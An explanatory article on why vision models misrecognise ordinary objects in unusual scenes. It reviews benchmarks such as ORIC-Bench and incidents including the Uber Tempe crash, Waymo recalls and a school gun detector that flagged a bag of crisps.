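The rest of a scene can mislead a vision-language model even when nobody has pasted or written anything into the picture. In a photograph of an office, GPT-5 found a computer mouse but answered that there was no train, despite a prominent one in the picture. In a photograph of a baseball field, it correctly answered that there was no car but reported a sports ball that wasn't there. Both examples come from *ORIC* (Object Recognition in Incongruous Context) by Li, Ling and colleagues (2025).

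A model that relies too much on the scene will miss objects that don't belong there, like the train in the office, and report absent objects that would belong, as with the baseball field. Only the train in the office is a recombination, because the baseball field shows nothing unusual.

### How ORIC picks its objects

Every question in the benchmark is of the form "Is there a train in the image?", and the photographs and labels come from COCO. To find objects that are present but unexpected, a program works through each photograph as follows:

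1. It adds up the area that each kind of object covers and splits the kinds at the median into a larger and a smaller half.
2. It gives GPT-5 the names of the larger kinds, such as "car, person, bottle", and asks whether one of the smaller kinds, such as a vase, is also in the image. GPT-5 doesn't see the picture, so it has to rely on common sense.
3. If GPT-5 answers "no", the object becomes a candidate. The program picks among the candidates at random.

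The program uses CLIP to choose objects that are expected in a photograph but absent from it. It first finds the most similar other photograph, as measured by CLIP. For each kind of object missing from the labels, it then measures how well a sentence such as "an image contains an oven" matches that second photograph. The objects with the best matches are used in questions whose right answer is "no".

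The full benchmark, ORIC-Bench, has 1,000 photographs and 2,000 questions, half with the answer "yes" and half "no". Li and colleagues asked the models each question in four wordings and averaged the results.

### From 50 questions to 2,000

Before building the benchmark, the researchers ran a pilot with 50 questions from POPE, an older test of whether models report objects that aren't there. In all 50, the object suited the scene. The researchers kept the photographs and the correct answers but changed the objects named in the questions by hand. They replaced "baseball bat" with "vehicle" for a baseball field where both were present. For a rural scene with a cow, "truck" became "sheep", neither of which was in the photograph.

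They scored the models by *F1*, which combines two rates. *Precision* is the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right, and *recall* is the share of present objects to which it answers "yes":

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On the full benchmark, for example, Qwen3-VL-8B had a precision of 82.96% and a recall of 74.55% for "yes" answers, which gives an F1 of about 78.5. Its F1 for "no" answers was 80.6, and the average of the two is the reported score of 79.55. Averaging penalises a model that always gives the same answer. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision answered "no" to everything and was right half the time, but its average F1 was 33.3, compared with about 50 for random guessing.

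| Model | Pilot, original objects | Pilot, changed objects | All of POPE | ORIC-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-7B | 96.0 | 58.0 | 87.0 | 74.8 |
| InternVL3-9B | 96.0 | 58.0 | 88.7 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 98.0 | 58.3 | 88.0 | 79.6 |
| GPT-5 | 100.0 | 60.8 | 88.6 | 78.6 |

(Two of the pilot scores for changed objects are slightly higher than the accuracy printed beside them, which is impossible when half the answers are "yes", so that table contains at least a small error.)

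Overall blur or poor lighting can't explain the pilot's drop of about 40 points, because the photographs stayed the same. But the pilot used only 50 hand-picked questions, and someone tossing a coin would get 30 or more of them right about one time in ten. The original questions were also easier than POPE as a whole. Comparing the two full benchmarks gives a smaller, more believable drop of 8 to 12 points.

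Qwen3-VL-8B scored highest of the 18 models on ORIC-Bench, and GPT-5 came second, less than a point behind. GPT-5 may have been at a slight disadvantage because it chose the unexpected objects, so each one goes against its own predictions.

Qwen and GPT-5 missed objects that were present more often than they reported objects that were absent. Qwen found 74.6% of the present objects and rejected 84.7% of the absent ones, while GPT-5 found 70.9% and rejected 86.6%. (The paper prints 88.6% for the last figure, but its other numbers for GPT-5 are consistent only with 86.6%.) LLaVA 1.6 with 13 billion parameters showed the opposite pattern, finding 81.5% and rejecting only 67.6%.

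### Smaller objects, vaguer names and missing labels

The method takes its unexpected objects from the smaller half of the objects in each photograph, so they could be hard to recognise simply because they are small. To check this, Li and colleagues sorted the objects present in both benchmarks' images by size. Small objects cover less than 24 by 24 pixels and large ones at least 96 by 96.

| Size of object | Share of POPE | Share of ORIC-Bench | GPT-5 found, POPE | GPT-5 found, ORIC-Bench |
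|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 27.6% | 44.8% | 78.2% | 67.9% |
| Medium | 34.9% | 41.2% | 88.5% | 71.7% |
| Large | 37.4% | 14.0% | 94.3% | 84.3% |

GPT-5 did worse on ORIC-Bench at every object size. It found about 88% of the present objects in POPE and 72% in ORIC-Bench, a drop of 16 points. By a rough estimate, it would have found about 85% in POPE if POPE had had ORIC-Bench's mix of sizes, so the mix accounts for roughly 3 of the 16 points. The result is similar for Qwen (3 of 14) and InternVL3 (3 of 18). Size could account for more of the drop, because the biggest objects in the medium category have 16 times the area of the smallest, and ORIC-Bench's medium objects may well be smaller than POPE's.

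Vague names are mainly a problem in the pilot, where "vehicle" replaced something as specific as "baseball bat". The full benchmark uses COCO's own names.

Missing labels are a more serious worry, but label errors explain little of the result. COCO's annotators overlooked some objects, and ORIC could pick out exactly those, because it selects unlabelled objects that CLIP rates as likely to be present. However, Li and colleagues inspected 300 questions by hand and found only six (2%) that were faulty. Allowing for the size of the sample, the true rate is probably below 5%, while even the best models got about 20% of the questions wrong. People also relabelled 200 of the questions, and Qwen's F1 against their answers was 78.6, almost the same as against the original labels.

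The same inspection found that in 125 of the 300 questions, the object was only borderline unexpected. Most of ORIC-Bench is thus milder than a train in an office, so models may do worse on very strange scenes than their average score on the benchmark suggests.

Lookalikes are harder to rule out. A sheep is plausible in a field with a cow, but it also looks like a cow, and both make CLIP more likely to select it. Li and colleagues compared absent objects chosen by CLIP with absent objects chosen at random. GPT-5 rejected 96.1% of the random objects and 84.5% of those chosen by CLIP. The object detector Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro rejected 85.5% and 53.1%. A detector has to draw its box around something, so in many of its errors it probably mistook a visible object for the absent one. Some of the language models' errors may also come from confusing similar objects rather than from the scene.

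### Evidence against expectation

Li and colleagues explain the errors as a conflict between the *local evidence*, meaning the pixels where the object is or would be, and what the scene leads the model to expect. When the local evidence is weak, the model answers according to what it expects.

Bayes' rule shows how this works. Suppose that a blurry shape in an office is five times as likely to appear if there is a train as if there isn't, and that there is one office picture with a train for every 100 without. (Both numbers are invented.) Then:

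odds of a train = strength of the evidence × odds before looking = 5 × 1/100 = 1/20

Odds of 1 to 20 are a probability of 1 in 21, or about 5%, so the model should answer "no" even though the pixels favour a train. The reverse can happen on the baseball field. If the odds of a ball are 9 to 1 before the model sees the image, and the pixels favour "no ball" by 3 to 1, the odds of a ball are still 3 to 1, so the model answers "yes".

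Relying on context in this way usually works. Among 21 offices with an equally ambiguous shape, "no" is the right answer in 20. But ORIC-Bench contains only cases like the remaining one, where the context suggests the wrong answer. Even a model that weighed its evidence perfectly would get such a question wrong, so a low score doesn't prove that a model reasons badly. It does show that the model's accuracy on ordinary photographs is a poor predictor of its accuracy on these scenes.

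If a train were clearly visible and the pixels favoured it by 10,000 to 1, the odds would be 100 to 1 that it was there, even in an office. A model that misses such a train must either be extracting too little evidence from the pixels or giving too much weight to how unlikely trains are in offices.

Yes-or-no answers hide some differences in confidence. A model that puts the probability of a train at 5% and one that puts it at 0.01% both answer "no". Li and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that marking answers only as right or wrong during training encourages a model to guess instead of expressing uncertainty.

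They also examined questions that a model got wrong in all four wordings and sorted the errors by the kind of expectation behind them. Expectations from the scene as a whole were the most common, with 23 to 25 errors per model, and they conclude that these are the hardest for current models. That doesn't follow, because such questions are also the most common in the benchmark. They made up 49% of the questions in the manual inspection and 47% of the sorted errors. The kind that causes more than its share of errors is the nearly complete set, such as a table laid with everything but a spoon. It made up 11% of the questions and 19% of the errors. (The paper gives 100 errors per model, but its categories add up to only 50.)

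### Weak evidence or too much expectation?

One way to tell these apart is to change a model's expectations without changing the picture. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, did this with edited images, such as a peacock with three legs, which models often say has two. They then added 16 examples to the prompt, each with a picture, a question and the right answer.

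The examples raised the largest Qwen3-VL model's accuracy by 27.2 points on images that broke expectations, but by only 2.9 points on ordinary ones. They add no information about the peacock picture itself, so the model must already have been extracting useful evidence about the legs. Training can also make a model rely somewhat less on expectations. After further training on 600 ORIC-style questions, Qwen3-VL-8B's F1 on ORIC-Bench rose from 79.55 to 82.79.

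The odds calculation suggests why the examples help. Where possible, the researchers balanced the examples between ordinary and altered images, so a model could infer that oddities are common in this test. If the chance of a train before looking rose from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2, the same 5-to-1 evidence would give a probability of 83% instead of 5%. The model should then also make more errors on ordinary pictures, and its accuracy on these did fall by 6.3 points in the leg-counting task. The smaller Qwen3-VL models gained much less, which suggests that they had less evidence to draw on or made less use of the examples. These images change a property of an object, not its surroundings, so the result applies to trains in offices only by analogy.

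Backgrounds affect how well image classifiers recognize objects. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted ImageNet objects onto increasingly unrelated backgrounds. Across 35 models, including CLIP, accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower on the least related backgrounds than on the most related ones. The drop remained when they controlled for the object's size and position and for visible edges.

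They then looked inside one of the models, a vision transformer, which divides the picture into patches and combines them into a single summary before answering. In some errors, many individual patches pointed to the right object but the combined summary did not. Using the patches to reorder the model's top answers raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the images they used to develop the method. However, most of the drop in accuracy came from pictures in which few patches pointed to the right object. Both explanations therefore seem to be true, with missing evidence the more common problem in this model.

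Bersch and colleagues also found that accuracy fell steadily as the two classes grew further apart in classifiers' representations, but not as the class names grew further apart in meaning. ORIC relies on a language model's common sense to find unexpected objects, so it may miss the combinations that are hardest for a vision system.

*DO-Bench* (2026) separates the two causes in vision-language models by keeping the picture fixed and adding text that makes an object seem less and less likely. Its results suggest that errors depend on both how accessible the visual evidence is and how strong the expectation is.

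### Other benchmarks from 2026

Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) also use unaltered photographs, including driving scenes, in *OODBench*. They look for common objects that have little to do with the rest of the scene or that appear in an unusual form. Two models, CLIP and BLIP-2, score how well each label matches its picture. For each model, a label counts as difficult if its score is very low or if the name of something else scores higher. Labels that are difficult for both models count as hard. *OODBench* contains about 40,000 yes-or-no questions.

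GPT-4o answered 91.95% of the ordinary questions correctly but only 65.13% of the hard ones, and most of the other models lost 20 to 30 points. These drops are larger than ORIC's, but their cause is less clear. CLIP may give an object a low score because it doesn't suit the scene, or because it is tiny, distant or half hidden. OODBench therefore shows that vision-language models have trouble with many of the same objects as CLIP, but not how much of that trouble comes from the scene.

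Asking models to reason step by step raised Gemini's accuracy on the hard questions from 63.5% to 73.5% but lowered GPT-4o's. On ORIC-Bench, it lowered Qwen's F1 by about one point.

Generated images allow more control over what is strange. Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, present ContraSense, a benchmark with five kinds of violation:

- **Context:** a wooden boat in a bathroom.
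- **Attribute:** a black banana.
- **Size:** a cat that towers over a city.
- **Physics:** a glass of water floating in the air.
- **Function or state:** a burning ice cube.

Each image has six multiple-choice questions about the objects, covering features such as their kind, colour and number. An image counts as correct only if all six answers are right, so a score can be much lower than the share of individual questions answered correctly. The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 60.03%, while people scored 96.04%. If the errors were independent, these scores would mean that GPT-4.1 got about 92% of the individual questions right and people more than 99%.

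All eight models did best on violations in which an object was in the wrong place. GPT-4.1 scored 62.3% on these, 45.5% on violations of function or state, and 86.1% on a matching set of ordinary images. Part of the difference between ordinary and strange images comes from the questions, because one of the six questions about the ordinary images was so predictable that models averaged over 95% on it even when the researchers replaced the picture with noise.

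*Multimodal UNcommonsense* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests explanation instead of recognition. Each of its 1,015 items pairs either an odd picture with an ordinary outcome or an ordinary picture with an odd outcome, and the model has to explain the connection. For example, the model might be shown blackened bananas and told that someone enjoyed the banana bread. GPT-4o judged whether each explanation was better than one that a person had written and a language model had polished.

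The win rate depends heavily on the judge. With five randomly chosen examples in the prompt, Phi-4's explanations of odd pictures won 63% of the time when GPT-4o judged them, but only 12% of the time when people judged a sample of 50. The benchmark is also weak evidence about whether models miss or invent objects, because a model can explain an outcome plausibly without recognising everything in the picture.

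### Where the newest models stand

None of these four benchmarks has published results for a model from the second half of 2026. The newest OpenAI model tested was GPT-5 on ORIC-Bench, GPT-4.1 on ContraSense and GPT-4o on OODBench, while *Multimodal UNcommonsense* covers seven small open models, including Gemma 3 and Phi-4. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), which uses altered images, also includes no models newer than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. When the models could compare an altered image with the original, GPT-5 correctly answered 65.0% of the questions about whether an object was present, and Claude Sonnet 4 correctly answered 54.2%.

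Researchers have tested newer models on related tasks. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) evaluated GPT-6 Astra and five other leading systems on 55 benchmarks. Astra scored 77.0 on general visual recognition, the best of the six, while people scored 98.9. None of the benchmarks focuses on objects in unlikely scenes. The closest is probably VLMsAreBiased, which includes animals with an extra leg, but the study reports only combined scores for each ability. *CueClash* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on a different conflict, between where objects are in space and where they appear in the picture, and the model answered 85.7% of the questions correctly. Neither study measured how often these models miss an object in an unlikely scene, such as a train in an office.

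## Unusual combinations met by deployed systems

A self-driving car or an alarm system has to act on the model's answer, whereas a benchmark only scores it. The software recognises an object, may predict where it will go, and applies rules to decide what to do. A person may then step in. An unusual scene can cause a failure at any of these steps, and in several of the best-documented incidents the main fault was not in the neural network's perception.

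### A woman pushing a bicycle

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across several lanes of road, away from any crossing. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

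Someone walking a bicycle across the traffic lanes at night is fairly rare, even though people, bicycles and roads are all ordinary and Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. One of Uber's cars had earlier hit a bent bollard that leaned out of a bicycle lane, another ordinary object in an unusual position.

The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the car hit her, but never labelled her as a pedestrian.

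| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
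| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and directly in its way |

The first label came from radar and the others from lidar. The woman became visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before the impact, so classifying her was a different task from naming the objects in a photograph.

The software predicted an object's path from a typical goal for that kind of object and the object's *tracking history*, the places where it had recently been. The goal of a vehicle or bicycle in a lane was to continue along the lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the software predicted that it would stay where it was. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier history.

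A simplified formula shows why that mattered:

future position = latest position + (latest position − earlier position) / (time between them) × time ahead

A person crossing a road at an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second moves 0.7 metres in half a second. From her positions at the start and end of that half second, a program can work out that she will move another 3.5 metres, about the width of a lane, in the next 2.5 seconds. If it discards the earlier position, it can't calculate her speed.

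The software began to build up a history again once a label persisted, but that history was very short. At 2.5 seconds before the impact, it had labelled the woman a bicycle for only 0.1 seconds, and at that pace she would have moved about 14 centimetres. This was presumably too little to outweigh the assumption that bicycles follow lanes. For most of the approach, the software therefore predicted that she would either stand still or travel along the neighbouring lane, staying out of the car's path in both cases. At 1.5 seconds before the impact, it planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking.

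The NTSB says the software didn't label her a pedestrian because Uber had not designed it to consider people who cross away from crossings. But the NTSB also describes how the software could predict such a person's path across the road if it kept labelling her as a pedestrian, so it can't have ignored such people entirely. The bicycle may have contributed to the missing label, because a person and a bicycle side by side don't look much like either one alone. Replaying the scene without the bicycle could test this.

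Uber's rules for emergencies delayed the response further. The software could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared, and braking could increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. If avoiding a collision required more than that, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber added this pause because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If the car still could not avoid the collision within the limits after the pause, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking as hard as it could to soften the impact.

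A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that the wrong predictions contributed much more to the crash than the pause before braking did. Within these limits, a car travelling at 44.6 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, including 26 metres while the braking builds up. The car was about 48 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the crash, so a correct prediction at that moment would have been just early enough. When the software first recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away. Braking immediately, without the pause, would have reduced the speed at impact only from 39 mph to about 35.

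The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might also have prevented the death, but it was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

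Perception failed in this crash, but the NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She had spent five of the last six seconds looking down towards where she had put her phone, and an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or hit her at a lower speed. The NTSB also faulted Uber for assessing risks poorly and for doing too little to keep its operators attentive.

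Uber afterwards changed the software so that it keeps an object's tracking history when the object's label changes. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the NTSB the new software would have identified the woman correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber already knew what had gone wrong in this scene, so this result is weak evidence that the software would handle other unusual scenes.

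### A pickup towed backwards

On 11 December 2023, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix, Arizona, hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car was carrying passengers, no one was injured, and the damage was minor.

Waymo described the scene in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The tow truck was driving straight ahead in a central lane meant for turning. The pickup faced backwards and stuck out at an angle into the lane to the right, where the Waymo cars were approaching from behind. The pickup's rearmost wheels, presumably its front wheels, pointed to one side, so it stayed at an angle and never swung into line behind the tow truck.

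In *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), Waymo says its software predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly because of a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks. The pickup neither moved roughly in the direction it faced, as most vehicles do, nor followed the truck pulling it, as most towed vehicles do. The software may have expected it to straighten out or turn away, but the filing does not give the predicted path and lists the cause as "not reported".

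Neither account suggests that the cars failed to detect the pickup, so the main fault was in prediction. A detector that drew perfect boxes around both trucks would not have prevented the collisions. A recognition benchmark would not have exposed the problem either, because each of its images shows a single moment.

The tow truck's driver also contributed to the scene by using the wrong lane, and did not pull over after the first collision, which gave the second Waymo car the chance to repeat the mistake. Such repetition is also a risk of running one program in a whole fleet. All 444 cars covered by the filing had the defect, so another car that met the same scene was likely to make the same mistake.

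Waymo describes the configuration as exceptionally rare, which is plausible given that its cars had driven more than 10 million miles without a human driver by February 2024. But the rarity of a scene doesn't show how well the software handles it. Two cars that encountered this one hit the pickup, and neither account gives the number that passed it safely, if any did.

Waymo installed a fix in every affected car between 20 December and 12 January. It filed the recall in February, and The Independent's *Two driverless cars crash into the same truck, prompting first Waymo recall* describes it as the company's first.

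Later recalls involved much more common objects, so a recall does not prove that a car met an unusual combination. InsideEVs reports that one in June 2024 concerned poles and similar objects, and NHTSA's *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier* records another in May 2025.

### Closed freeways and flooded roads

In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 of its driving systems over a comparable problem. The software could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone, according to a notice from NHTSA. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that some cars had driven past signs that closed the ramps. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) gives a total of at least 13 incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. Waymo kept its cars off freeways while it worked on a fix.

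The June recall apparently did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

Signs, barriers and freeway lanes are ordinary objects, but together they can mean that a usable-looking road is closed. It is unclear whether the cars missed the signs, recognised them without applying them to the lane ahead, or relied too heavily on a map that showed the road as open. According to Motor1, Waymo planned to make the software detect construction zones and avoid entering them. This suggests that the cars may have failed to recognise the zones, though they may instead have lacked a rule against entering them. The cars that failed to stay stopped for police must have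 stopped at first, so they had probably detected a reason to stop.

The cause of another recall, in May 2026, is clearer. The recall followed an incident on 20 April in which an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* explains that on faster roads the cars could detect standing water and slow down but then fail to stop. The main fault was therefore in the software's response to the hazard, not in perception. As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps.

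### A bag of crisps

On 20 October 2025, police officers with drawn guns handcuffed and searched students outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after a gun-detection system mistook one student's bag of crisps for a firearm. The system, made by Omnilert, searches images from the school district's cameras for people and the objects around them. Because it does not need to predict movements as a self-driving car does, the incident depended only on recognition, the rules for sending alerts, and how people responded to them.

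Most of the times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update*. The time when police sent officers comes from the students' later legal complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

| Time | What people did |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert's reviewers approved the software's alert and sent it on |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police representative reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
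| 7:17 | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct |
| 7:21 | Police sent officers to the school |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrived |

People therefore reviewed the image before anyone called the police, but disagreed about it. Omnilert's reviewers thought it showed a gun, while the three officials correctly concluded that it did not. A company spokesman told The Baltimore Banner that the object still looks like a gun to most people. The student, who was 16, said police had shown him the image and that it looked like a bag of crisps. Omnilert has declined to release the image, citing privacy, so outsiders can't judge whether an attentive person would have made the same mistake.

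The cause of the recognition error is also disputed. The company blames the lighting, the colours of the bag and the way the student held it. The Baltimore Banner later reported that Maryland's Inspector General for Education found the alert was based on the movement, position and angle of the student's hand. He was holding something that extended slightly beyond his fingers, at an angle near his hip or pocket. Both explanations involve several harmless cues that together resembled a gun. Students often hold bags of crisps, though, so the only unusual part may have been the pose or the light. Running the software on the same pose with an empty hand, and on the same bag lying on a bench, would show how much the pose and the bag each contributed.

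According to the complaint, the system gave a 90% probability of a gun, but that number is hard to take at face value. The Inspector General found that the system had produced thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1% required anyone to contact the police. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that the students' lawyers interpret this as a false-alarm rate above 99%. The true rate could be somewhat lower, because an alert about a toy gun might be an understandable detection that needed no police response. The lawyers' figure also covers all alerts, whatever probability the software gave them.

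Even a low error rate produces many false alerts when a system watches thousands of cameras. One of the students' lawyers told WMAR-2 News (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*) that the county's schools have 12 false alarms a day. Across the 7,000 cameras that the school district reported, that is one false alarm per camera about every 19 months. Nearly all alerts can be false even at this low rate, because guns so rarely appear in front of any one camera.

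Requiring a higher probability before sending an alert would reduce false alarms, but the system would miss more guns. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed another student in the cafeteria, then killed himself. NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company* describes a lawsuit alleging that Omnilert's software was running at the school and failed to detect the handgun. According to the complaint, a school district spokesman said the gunman had not been close enough for an accurate reading. Omnilert calls missing a real gun "the worst possible outcome", which is a reasonable argument for sending doubtful images to people if they can reliably stop a false alarm.

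In Baltimore County they could not. The alert went to 15 people, ten of them in the police department. School administrators received alerts only for information, but nothing prevented them from acting on one. The Inspector General found that the principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the video on a phone, which made the separate cancellation message easy to overlook. The principal noticed the cancellation only after contacting the police.

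The lawsuit the students filed in November 2026 gives a harsher account, alleging that the principal overrode the cancellation and that the officers had the image but did not look at it properly before drawing their guns. No court has ruled on these claims. In either account, the recognition error started the incident, but people had corrected it within two minutes, and the armed response happened mainly because they communicated the correction badly.

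Practice in Charles County, also in Maryland, supports this reading. The county uses the same software but sends alerts only to its security team. Its head of school security told The Baltimore Banner that his district had had no false positives, and said that limiting recipients can prevent miscommunication. The Inspector General likewise recommended that Baltimore County review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train them twice a year.

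The Inspector General found no racial bias in the system, although the student's family, who are Black, suspect it. One reason given for the finding is that the software analyzes moving objects and does not factor in race. That alone doesn't rule out bias, because a network can make more mistakes with some groups of people even without data on who belongs to which group. Comparing false alarm rates between groups would be a better test.

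### Traffic cones on bonnets

In July 2023, protesters in San Francisco stopped driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The group, Safe Street Rebel, complained that the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles. It called the protest the "Week of Cone" and timed it to come before a 13 July hearing where the state regulator would decide whether Waymo and its competitor Cruise could expand their services. In a video quoted by Fortune (2023), the group told people to place the cone gently and make sure the car was empty.

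KQED, a public broadcaster, reports that the car's side lights began flashing orange and the car stayed where it was. A Mission Local reporter watched the group stop a Waymo and a Cruise car on one street within 45 minutes. In the protesters' experience, company staff could arrive to rescue a car in as little as ten minutes. The regulator approved the expansion anyway, by three votes to one.

A cone on a car's bonnet is an ordinary object in an unusual place. Nobody outside the companies seems to know why it stops the car, because neither Waymo nor Cruise answered KQED's questions about it. The perception system may have correctly detected a cone directly ahead, and a rule may then have forbidden the car to drive into it. Such a rule makes sense for a cone on the road, but a cone on the bonnet moves with the car and would block it indefinitely. The cone may also have covered a sensor, or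 the software may have detected tampering and stopped the car. None of these explanations requires a network to have mistaken the cone for something else.

Testing the car with a cardboard box the size of the cone would narrow down the cause. If the box also stopped the car, the cause could not be a response to cones in particular. If only the cone stopped it, recognition of the cone probably played a part.

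The cars stayed stopped while the cone was in place, so prediction was probably not the main problem. Stopping may even have been right for a car that could not be sure of its surroundings. But an empty taxi had to wait for someone to come and remove the cone, which a human driver could have done in a few seconds.

The protesters wanted the car to stop. They needed no knowledge of its software, could find a cone on the street, and didn't need the car to mislabel anything. If the car correctly detected an obstacle, the cone was an attack on the taxi service but not an adversarial example, because no model made an error.

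### Deliberate use outside research

The cones are a clear case of people outside research deliberately putting an ordinary object in an odd place to defeat a deployed system. They wanted to disrupt a service, not to injure anyone. It is unclear whether anyone has used an unusual combination of objects to cause harm by making a network misidentify something.

Such attacks may well be rare, since laboratory attempts to make clothing look like traffic objects seldom worked reliably and a saboteur usually has easier methods. Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents with its self-driving test cars before the Tempe crash, and in two of them a passing pedestrian vandalised a stationary car.

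A gun detector might be a more attractive target than a car. The attacker would need only a harmless object that the software mistakes for a gun. In the Kenwood incident, such an object brought armed police to a school even after officials had recognised the mistake. Baltimore County's schools had already told people not to bring lookalike weapons onto their grounds, but that rule does not cover ordinary objects such as a bag of crisps.

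Attacks of this kind would also be hard to identify afterwards, because a cone or a snack bag, like a leaf on a traffic sign, could have got there by accident. The NTSB could explain the Tempe crash in detail because Uber supplied a second-by-second record of what the software had detected and predicted, but even such a record would not show whether someone had placed an object on purpose.

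## What the cases share and why networks fail on them

The objects in these cases were ordinary, and in most cases a person would have recognised them all immediately. But the errors seem to have several causes.

| Case | Who chose the combination | What was wrong in the output | Did the error transfer? | Best-supported cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball on a grey whale | Researchers, from a map of features | "Great white shark" | Not tested | Shared feature plus added-up evidence |
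| Noodles in a frying pan | Researchers, from the same map | "Wok" | Not tested | Spurious correlation |
| Igloo in a corridor | Researchers, from descriptions of neurons | "Clean room" | No | Shared feature |
| Blue water in a swimming hole | Researchers, from descriptions of neurons | "Grotto" | Yes, to many networks | Spurious correlation |
| Elephant in a living room | Researchers, trying many positions | Elephant missed or called a chair, cup missed | Five detectors made similar errors | Evidence mixed between objects |
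| Apple labelled "iPod" | Researchers | "iPod" | Yes, similar errors in many CLIP-type models | Feature shared by a thing and its name |
| Train in an office | Nobody (a program selected the photograph) | Train missed | Similar errors in other models | Expectation from the scene |
| Woman pushing a bicycle | Nobody | No "pedestrian" label, wrong path | Unknown | Discarded tracking history; cause of the labels unclear |
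| Pickup towed backwards | Nobody | Wrong path | Second car with the same software | Motion prediction |
| Bag of crisps | Nobody | "Gun" | Unknown | Disputed |
| Cone on a bonnet | Protesters | Possibly nothing | Two companies' cars stopped | Unknown, perhaps a safety rule |

The last four cases are little help in explaining why networks misrecognise things, because in some the main fault came after recognition, and in the others nobody outside the companies knows what the network responded to. The laboratory cases point to four causes: networks add up evidence without regard to which object it belongs to, use the same feature for unrelated things, rely on spurious correlations, and give too much weight to the surrounding scene.

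### Adding up evidence from separate patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested how well a network can classify photographs if it can only add up local evidence. They altered ResNet-50, a standard classifier, so that each unit in its last layer sees only a small square of the picture, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The resulting "BagNet" works in three steps:

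1. It computes 2,048 features for each square.
2. A linear classifier turns those features into a score for every class.
3. The network averages the scores over all the squares and applies softmax.

The arrangement of the squares does not affect the model's answer. Brendel and Bethge point out that five loose wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a whole bicycle.

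With squares 33 pixels wide, each covering about 2% of the picture, the network's top five labels included the right one for 87.6% of ImageNet's test photographs. With 17-pixel squares the figure was 80.5%, about the same as for AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular in 2012. A network can therefore do well on ImageNet without working out which parts belong together, and training on ImageNet does little to teach it this.

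Some of the BagNet's errors look like natural recombinations. It labelled a photograph of a cleaver "Granny Smith" because the edges of some green cucumber pieces looked like an apple. VGG-16, an ordinary network from 2014, also got this photograph wrong.

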